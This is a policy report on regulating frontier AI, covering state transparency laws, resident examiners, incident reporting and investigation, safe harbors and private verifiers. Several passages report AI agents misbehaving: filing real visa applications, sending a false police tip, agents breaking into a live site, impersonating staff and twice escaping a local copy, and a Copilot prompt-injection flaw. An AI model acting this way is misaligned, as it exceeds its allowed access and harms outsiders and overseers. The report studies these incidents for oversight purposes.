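Ziosi and colleagues, in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, accept that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several practical decisions remain, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The report warns that early choices will shape California's approach for years. Its view of SB 53 as a critical first step deserves some caution because the lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the California Report, as did Mariano-Florentino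 Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic.

In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey reaches a similar view from a more free-market position. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Few people on either side seem to regard transparency as the final step.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 when she signed it in December 2025.

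| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible office | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk summaries, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents |
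| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York's choice of department may matter, because the Department of Financial Services already examines banks and insurers and is used to questioning companies that know more about their business than the state does. California's emergency office mainly plans for earthquakes, fires and similar disasters.

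Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Unlike the other two states' laws, it requires an independent audit.

### Examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal from November, would keep officials inside a company while it builds a model, which neither the EU nor any of these states does. The proposal has no named author, so it is hard to tell how much political support it has.

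As a first step, NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define a common scale of danger from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have its own safeguards, much as laboratories that handle dangerous germs follow stricter rules at higher biosafety levels. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. This would remove the main weakness of SB 53, which lets each company choose its own definition of danger.

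Federal examiners would then work at the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check whether safeguards matched the level of hazard. Their work would cover only national security, not content moderation or business decisions. Under the proposal's section on military AI, contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks could be liable for the resulting harm. The proposal does not explain whether an examiner who found a dangerous model could stop the company from using it.

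Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* describes a similar system in more detail through a fictional year at a company called Unicorn AI. A team of 10 to 12 examiners works there permanently and sees internal test results and records of who raised which concerns. Unicorn must give 45 days' notice before it uses a new model internally, and a separate federal team gets 30 days to test the model without its usual safeguards. When that team finds that the model is better at hacking than Unicorn had reported, Unicorn's own published framework requires the company to pause internal use.

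The story shows how the parts might fit together, but everyone in it behaves reasonably and the examiners are always competent. Real examiners have a mixed record. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives although around 65 federal examiners worked inside the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had withheld important information about the trades from the examiners. Supervisors had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed in 2023, with 31 supervisory findings still open. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix the problems.

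Inspectors who work on a company's premises for years can also come to adopt its point of view. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally moves them after seven years at most. AI examiners might need to move sooner, because the companies they oversee could offer them much higher salaries.

A resident examiner might have seen the warning that OpenAI's staff dismissed in June 2026, two weeks before the attack. That is far earlier than the government would have been informed under any reporting law. To prevent the attack, the examiner would also have needed to recognize the danger and have the power to stop the test.

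### Cost and competing rules

SB 53 probably imposes modest costs on the companies it covers. Many had published safety frameworks before the law required them, and the revenue threshold spares smaller developers most of the work. Cost is a stronger objection to examiners and to tests before internal use. The fictional Unicorn is the twelfth company in its system, and giving all twelve a team the size of Unicorn's would take 120 to 144 examiners. That is about as many people as the whole AI Office employs, and the specialists who test the models would be additional. A wait of 45 days is also long in an industry where new models appear every few months. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a fair point that a fixed timetable at least lets companies plan, but they would still lose the time.

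Critics also object to the growing number of different state AI laws. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that this patchwork is costly and confusing and that a federal law should replace it. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft from September would have overridden state AI laws and given the federal government the power to block unsafe models. A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) replied in a letter to Senate leaders that federal rules should be a minimum that states can add to, and that the government, not the companies, should set the standards.

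So far the patchwork of laws is less of a burden than critics suggest. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and METR (2025) has published a sample framework that draws on both the EU Code and SB 53, so one document may meet much of what several laws require. But METR does not believe the sample would reduce risks to an acceptable level. A company could therefore satisfy several governments with the same inadequate document, which is a better reason to strengthen the standards than to have fewer laws.

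Differences between state laws will matter more if other states follow Illinois and add audits with their own rules. A single federal standard would then be easier to justify. But if a federal law overrode state laws immediately and its own duties began 18 months later, as most duties in the SAFE draft would, American developers would have fewer obligations in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal regulator is ready to enforce the federal law.

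### Who would do the work?

The shortage of expertise is the most serious of the three objections, because it applies to every design that goes beyond collecting documents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the main requirements of a federal framework proposed by OpenAI depend on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist and will take years to develop. The November proposal's six-month deadline for a hazard scale looks optimistic for the same reason. Agencies could probably define the levels in that time, but examiners would also need reliable tests to assign a model to a level.

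Supporters of regulation can reply that evaluators learn by working on frontier models, and that a legal right of access lets more of them do so. If regulators waited until testing methods were mature, developers would do most of the learning. This is a good reason to start with powers to obtain information and access, and to add stricter rules as the tests improve.

A capable regulator needs enough staff as well as time to prepare. The EU had two years to prepare, but its unit for the most advanced models still had only 36 people. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament warned that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

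The Commission can hire outside experts for evaluations in the meantime. Its July regulation requires it to consider whether a candidate has had a contract with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. That is a sensible precaution against conflicts of interest, but it could rule out many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, since developers often pay them to do it.

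## How do incident reporting and investigation systems work?

No regulator has enough evaluators to watch every frontier model, so regulators depend on others to tell them when something goes wrong. An incident reporting system gives those people a place to send the information and sometimes requires them to send it. For a report to prevent a second accident, someone has to notice the first one and decide to report it. The office that receives the report then has to judge its urgency, investigators have to find the cause, and other developers have to learn about it and change what they do.

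### Noticing the event

In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The police criticized a delay of about two months, but for most of that time Anthropic did not know about the tip. Reporting deadlines usually run from discovery, so Anthropic would probably have met a 15-day deadline. A duty to monitor tests more closely would have helped the police more than a shorter deadline.

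Automated monitoring misses many failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. More sensitive monitors would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms for staff to check. Established high-risk industries routinely look for near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

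Sometimes the developer cannot detect an incident involving its own model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a University of Toronto experiment which showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of an openly released model cannot see what people do with their copies, so the first report of such a worm would probably come from a victim or a security company. California's channel accepts reports from the public as well as from developers, which makes it more useful in such cases than one open only to developers.

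### Deciding whether to report

Whether a developer has to report an event depends on how the law defines an incident. The AI Incident Database includes events in which AI nearly caused harm. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is similar, but most kinds of harm must be more severe to count.

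California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident. Three involve harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers must report such deception even if nobody is hurt, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

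Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, took a broader approach in October 2026. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise human oversight or the limits its operator set. The definition applies whether or not the agent affects anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies do not treat the agent's actions as the main cause of a control incident, although the attack may still be a cybersecurity incident.

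The definitions lead to different results for an incident in another Anthropic test. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. This looks like a control incident under the federal guidance. It probably did not meet California's definition, because nobody was injured and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic. It probably did not meet the EU's definition either, because the harm was slight. Anthropic reported it to the government anyway.

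| | California | EU, for the most capable general-purpose models | Planned US federal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or certain kinds of deception by a model | Serious incidents, mostly defined by actual harm | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems; no final definition yet |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for an initial report under the Code of Practice | "Immediately", according to the task force, but with no legal deadline |
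| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in 24-hour cases | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Federal officials, still to be settled |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests; officials may share reports with other parts of government | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Not yet announced |

The EU's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. The Code of Practice sets similar limits for developers of the most capable general-purpose models and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. New York's law will give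 developers 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

The federal system is still a plan. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the visa applications prompted the Super Intelligence Force's first action. The task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

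The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Such threats may persuade a company to report a large incident, but they are less suited to routine reports of small ones, because a company cannot tell in advance which omission would anger the government.

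None of the three channels appears to have published a count of reports. According to the law firm Goodwin, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries from 1 January 2027, but they will contain only anonymized and aggregated information. Because there are so few large developers, the office may have to leave out many details to avoid identifying one. EU authorities have received at least one notification, from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Qiao and colleagues include published records of specific incidents among their five criteria for a national reporting system, and these channels have done little to meet that criterion so far.

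Companies therefore still make many of the decisions about what to report, when and how, as Fischer and Presta (2026) observed at the end of November in *AI Goes Off Script*. Some have disclosed a good deal. In September OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

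Smaller organizations have been open about incidents too. In October the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization, where they tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they twice got back to the real one. Both organizations published accounts of the incident. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, attributes this openness partly to each organization's certainty that the other would publish. That pressure exists only when an outsider has noticed the incident, so it does little to make companies disclose failures that only they know about.

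### Sorting the reports

An official who receives a report has to decide whether it needs immediate action, a full investigation or only an entry in a database. AI incidents have no standard severity scale to guide that decision, and the three federal agencies list severity scores as future work.

Incidents are difficult even to count and date. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs, or that harms people through many separate uses of one model, is one incident or many. The answer can determine whether many small harms together reach a law's reporting threshold. In its draft form, the European Commission asks when an incident ended but doesn't say whether it means when the developer fixed the system or when the harm stopped.

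Another unsolved question is how many incidents to collect reports on. Some researchers want developers to report every incident and near miss, because small failures can reveal a pattern. But each report takes time to write and read, and an office that receives thousands of minor ones may overlook a serious one. Bommasani and colleagues suggest combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from the businesses and people who use their models. They also advise governments to make reporting requirements easy to change, which would let an office start with narrow requirements and widen them as it hires staff.

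What a report should contain depends on its purpose. California requires only the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. That is enough to alert an official but not to explain why the model acted as it did. The Commission asks for a likely cause at first and leaves firm conclusions to a final report. This is sensible because a developer that must explain an incident within days will often have to guess.

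### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to notice information, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out. Calling these errors "cognitive" describes what the agent did and does not imply that it thinks like a person.

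Most incidents involve more than one of these causes. In the visa case, the broken practice form was a contextual factor, the agent's access to the live internet may have been a system factor, and using the real form was a bad decision. Each suggests a different remedy, so an investigator who stops at the model's decision may miss an easier one.

| Evidence | What to include in the report | What to keep for investigators |
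|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant extracts without personal data | All inputs, outputs and written reasoning, with times |
| System documents | Exact model version, public documentation and settings | Training details, records of changes and a way to give secure access to the model |
| Tools | Name, version and what the tool lets the agent do | What the agent did with it, what came back, and any errors |

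A vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows why investigators need these records. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the instructions from a user's request or had recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the logs and the model's written reasoning to find out, and even these might not be enough, because a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

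Investigators may also need to recreate the event, as AISI did when it simulated its July test. That requires the same version of the model, which the developer may have replaced within months.

Logs can disappear even sooner. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage. Companies may keep records of their own tests for longer. But if the same default had applied to the Philadelphia test, the record of the false tip would have been deleted before anyone at Anthropic knew it mattered. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an investigation needs them or an agent does risky work such as handling money. Longer storage puts users' privacy at greater risk, since the logs often contain what they typed.

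Developers usually investigate incidents themselves. GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. The limited, voluntary investigations after the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered.

### An investigator that cannot punish

Aviation separates the search for causes from punishment. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and can demand evidence. It brings in manufacturers and airlines for their technical knowledge but excludes their lawyers and insurers. It then publishes a probable cause and recommendations. It cannot fine anyone or change a rule, and courts cannot use its final reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, can still punish violations.

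This separation lets the NTSB criticize the regulator as well as the companies. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Within six weeks the NTSB reported 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in just over three years, and called for urgent changes to a helicopter route. The FAA had the records of these near misses before the crash but had not acted on the pattern, a failure that better reporting would not have fixed.

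*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with aviation and nuclear power as sectors whose accidents could threaten national security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. If it were modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents, the agency would have to publish interim findings well before the one to two years that NTSB investigations often take, because the developer may have retired the model by then. It would also need a legal right to the developer's logs, because a failed AI agent, unlike a crashed aircraft, may leave no physical evidence.

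The United States briefly had a similar body for cyberattacks. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work in the Department of Homeland Security the next year. Its members came from government and from technology and security companies. In April 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft accepted responsibility and later tied part of its executives' pay to security.

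In January 2025, soon after President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board before they had finished investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecommunications companies. No statute protected the board, so officials could end its work with a memo. The board also lacked the power to demand documents, and some of its members worked for competitors of the companies under review.

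An AI investigation board created by executive order would have the same weakness. The NTSB is better protected because Congress established it by statute and gave its members fixed terms. But that protection is incomplete, since Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair in May 2025, before the vice chair's term had ended.

### Confidential reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) handles events that did not end in an accident. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

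The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the programme in 1976, and the FAA pays for it. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports. NASA's analysts read each report, call the sender with any questions, remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form that identifies the sender. They warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards and put many of the anonymized reports in a public database.

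The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in another way, it waives the penalty for anyone who reported it to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was not deliberate and the person has had no other violation in the past five years. The system has received more than two million reports. Researchers cannot use them to calculate how often an error occurs, because nobody knows how many errors go unreported, but the reports show which errors recur and how they happen.

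*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) also examines whether AI incident reports should go to a regulator. The October guidance creates channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA, none of which regulates developers. But Andrew Ferguson, one of the four leaders of the task force planning the wider reporting system, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies. Without clear limits on who sees the reports, developers have reason to treat the new system as a way of reporting to an enforcement agency.

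A copy of the ASRS would also work less well for companies than for pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so removing a company's name may not hide its identity. It would suit individual engineers and testers better. SB 53's whistleblower protection probably would not cover someone who sees an agent bypass a minor control, but that person might report it to a body that promised confidentiality.

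Developers also need to learn from each other. By late 2025, several, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they used the agreement. Government efforts are also at an early stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a workshop with more than 400 participants, listed evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers and users as areas for further work.

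### Candor and accountability

A candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer notes that prosecutors and plaintiffs would want the same information. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep reports short and vague, which makes the reports less useful for preventing future incidents.

Governments can encourage fuller reports with a safe harbor, which protects companies from penalties if they meet certain conditions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses. Bommasani and colleagues also think safe harbors can help, especially when companies do not share the regulator's interest in reporting a risk.

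In mid-November, the Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. A month earlier, the task force had warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". The change makes sense if the government mainly wants information, but the protection is weak because it is a recommendation to agencies and cannot stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing.

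Other parts of the government want more liability. In October the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, although experts doubted that existing law covers agents that act on their own (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A company that expects criminal charges will not write a frank report unless the law limits how prosecutors can use it.

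But protecting those who report can also shield negligence. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA, through a voluntary disclosure programme, that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. The programme normally spared airlines a fine if they fixed the problem at once, but Southwest kept flying the aircraft for several more days, and an FAA supervisor allowed it. The public learned of this a year later, after FAA inspectors had complained to Congress. The FAA then proposed a fine of $10.2 million. The programme had produced the report, but it also let the airline and a friendly official make a serious violation look settled.

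A better safe harbor would bar regulators from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs and testimony. It would protect companies only if they reported promptly, preserved the logs and stopped the dangerous activity, and it would not cover deliberate violations. People harmed by an incident should also keep their right to compensation, because they did not agree to bear losses so that other companies could learn.

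### Which events suit which system

Confidential reporting with strong protection from punishment works best for near misses that stay inside a company. An agent that finds a hole in its sandbox but does not use it has harmed nobody, and outsiders would probably never hear of it without a report. Punishment would therefore mostly discourage disclosure. Reports should go to a technical body that can spot the same weakness at several companies and warn the others.

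When an agent affects outsiders, as in the visa and Philadelphia cases, reporting should be mandatory even if the harm is small. The people affected need to know quickly so they can check their systems or stop acting on false information. Modest penalties for late reports make sense here, as does leniency for companies that report promptly and fix the cause.

An independent investigation is worthwhile after deaths or major damage, and after less harmful events that reveal a new kind of failure. The Hugging Face breach did limited damage, but it raised questions for every company testing similar agents. An AI board that could investigate only fatal incidents would have to ignore such a case.

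Safe harbors should not cover concealment, false statements or decisions to continue after a clear warning. Cases where staff saw a warning but misjudged it, such as OpenAI's alert in June, are harder. Punishing every misjudgment would give staff a reason not to write down their doubts, but full protection would reward a company that chose not to look closely. The FAA distinguishes honest mistakes from deliberate violations. Applying that distinction to AI would require developers to record what their staff saw and why they let a test continue, as well as what the agent did.

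## Can independent private verifiers check developers' claims?

Safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports consist mostly of developers' claims about themselves. Somebody has to check these claims, but few governments have the staff to do it. One option is to let private experts check them under public supervision.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) offers a detailed plan for using private verifiers. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies the plan would regulate. They argue that legislatures are too slow to turn public goals into technical requirements, and that industry standards bodies have the technical skill but lack the democratic authority to decide questions of value, such as what counts as discrimination.

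Under their plan, therefore, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators, each of which has to show that its methods achieve that outcome. Companies must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which one and can switch. The regulators compete on price and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on safety, because a regulator that misses the government's target can lose its licence. The basic structure dates from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

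For frontier models, Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. A government would announce a date by which every developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license the testers. The group would start with a broad principle that a tester's work should justify high confidence that skilled attackers could not get dangerous help from the model. It would review the testers often and add more specific requirements as the science improved.

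The plan could also make it easier for companies to operate under different national rules, without requiring governments to agree on a common standard first. Each country would license the private regulators it trusted, and a company could choose one licensed in every market it wanted to enter.

The market is the hardest part to apply to frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition will be difficult to sustain if only two or three companies develop a type of AI. A verifier with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income when one leaves, which gives every client some power over it. Governments also have to pay for proper supervision of the private regulators. Hadfield and Clark cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example. Before the crashes, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems and spent far too little on oversight.

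The independent verification organizations (IVOs) in recent American laws are a more limited version of Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, which could write detailed rules and fine companies. An IVO only checks whether a system meets stated requirements and reports the result.

### From designation to renewal

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe how independent private verifiers should check developers' claims. Some of them work for organizations that evaluate AI and might gain from a larger market, but they openly acknowledge that much of the necessary system does not exist yet.

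California's SB 813 (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires organizations applying to be verifiers to describe their qualifications, methods and benchmarks. A state agency will judge their technical skill and their independence from the companies they assess. The agency must also write procedures for suspending a verifier over problems such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. Kalkar and colleagues propose limiting each approval to one kind of work, so that approval to evaluate AI tutors would not cover hacking tests.

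Next, before testing begins, the verifier should define the scope of the check by recording the system's version and intended use, the question to be answered and the methods. A finding about one version may not apply to the next version or to another use of the same version. For example, a company might use one model both to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and perhaps only the first use needs an outside check.

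In Hadfield and Clark's plan, the government decides which risks count and how much risk is acceptable. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which sets up a pilot programme for IVOs, each applicant instead proposes the harms it will cover, the acceptable level of risk and the way to measure it. The state then approves or rejects the application. This spares officials much technical work, but it lets private bodies draft the value judgments that Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to make.

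To check a developer's claims, a verifier may need training records, internal test results and interviews with staff, as well as logs and complaints from the organizations that use the system. Without such access, it would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", a phrase Kalkar and colleagues quote. They want an arbitrator to settle disputes about access, and they want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding so that a company gains nothing by withholding records. Auditors of older software have faced the same problem. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system, and failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely records.

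The verifier runs its own tests or supervises the company's. Even a skilled tester can use a method that does not measure what it is meant to. Forensic science checks examiners' skill and the validity of their methods separately. Laboratories can test their examiners with simulated cases, while scientists review whether a technique works. AI evaluation has no established system for checking either testers or methods.

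The verifier's finding should list the requirements the system met, those it failed and anything the verifier could not assess. Kalkar and colleagues would let the company respond and correct faults, and the verifier would then test again. The supervising body would get the full report, and the public would get a shorter statement of the result and its limits.

Findings can also go out of date, so Connecticut will require verifiers to reassess a model after a material change to its training data, deployment context or intended use. Reassessing at fixed intervals is simpler but suits frontier AI less well, because a developer can release several models in a year. Connecticut may also revoke a verifier's status if a model it verified causes the kind of harm that verification was supposed to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the verifier's methods.

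### Laws that create verifiers and laws that require them

California and Connecticut will have official verifiers that nobody has to use. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), by contrast, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, but no public body approves the auditors. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require outside audits of AI models.

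Virginia retreated furthest from its original plan. Its bill first proposed a licensing scheme, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The enacted version, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), only orders a study of whether one would be feasible. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) lists when it was approved and took effect. The Ohio bill and the two federal proposals had not become law when Kalkar and colleagues reviewed them in October 2026.

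| Law or bill | Status | Creates official verifiers? | Obliges developers to use one? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; the state has until 1 January 2028 to set up designation | Yes | No | GovBuddy |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted; pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031 | Yes, up to five | No | Connecticut General Assembly |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | No | Yes, every year | DLA Piper |
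| Virginia HB 797 | Approved 8 April 2026; in force since 1 July | No, orders a study | No | FastDemocracy |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Would license them | No | Kalkar and colleagues |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Would license them | Would require two audits a year | Kalkar and colleagues |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Would license them | Would require an assessment every six months | Kalkar and colleagues |

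Only the two federal proposals combine approved verifiers with a duty to use them. States could partly achieve this combination by relying on each other's laws. Illinois, for example, requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", and could treat a designation by California as evidence of it.

SB 813 also became weaker on its way through the legislature. An earlier version would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law requires the agency to decide which organizations are competent to assess a model, but does not set a minimum level of safety for the model. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

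An Illinois auditor will mainly check whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, chiefly to write a safety framework covering ten topics, follow it and publish summaries of its risk assessments. A developer with a weak framework can follow it perfectly and pass without being safe. The audit must also examine internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. That could be the most useful part, since outsiders can learn little from a published framework about who can stop a release.

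The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer can make the auditor work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The developer removes trade secrets and security details from the report before publishing it. DLA Piper points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. Officials may therefore have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

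Kalkar and colleagues object more broadly that most of these laws concentrate on frontier developers and catastrophic risk. They report that a draft bill from Anthropic would have the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as an attack that could kill 50 people. A hospital that buys an AI system needs to know whether it works reliably for its own patients, and a test for bioweapons knowledge does not measure that. The objection is sound for IVOs in general, but it is a weaker reason to change the frontier laws, because hospitals already have regulators, while no other American body has clear authority to check a developer's claims about catastrophic risk.

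### Who pays and who chooses

California and Illinois both let the company under assessment pay its verifier. Both forbid payments that depend on the result, and Illinois also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. These rules prevent a developer from paying for a favorable result, but it can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, which gives an auditor who wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient. Banks similarly shopped among credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

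Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay mandatory fees into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose a verifier for each company and pay it from the fund. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the company nor the first verifier could block.

There is good evidence from another field that such changes can work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

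The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

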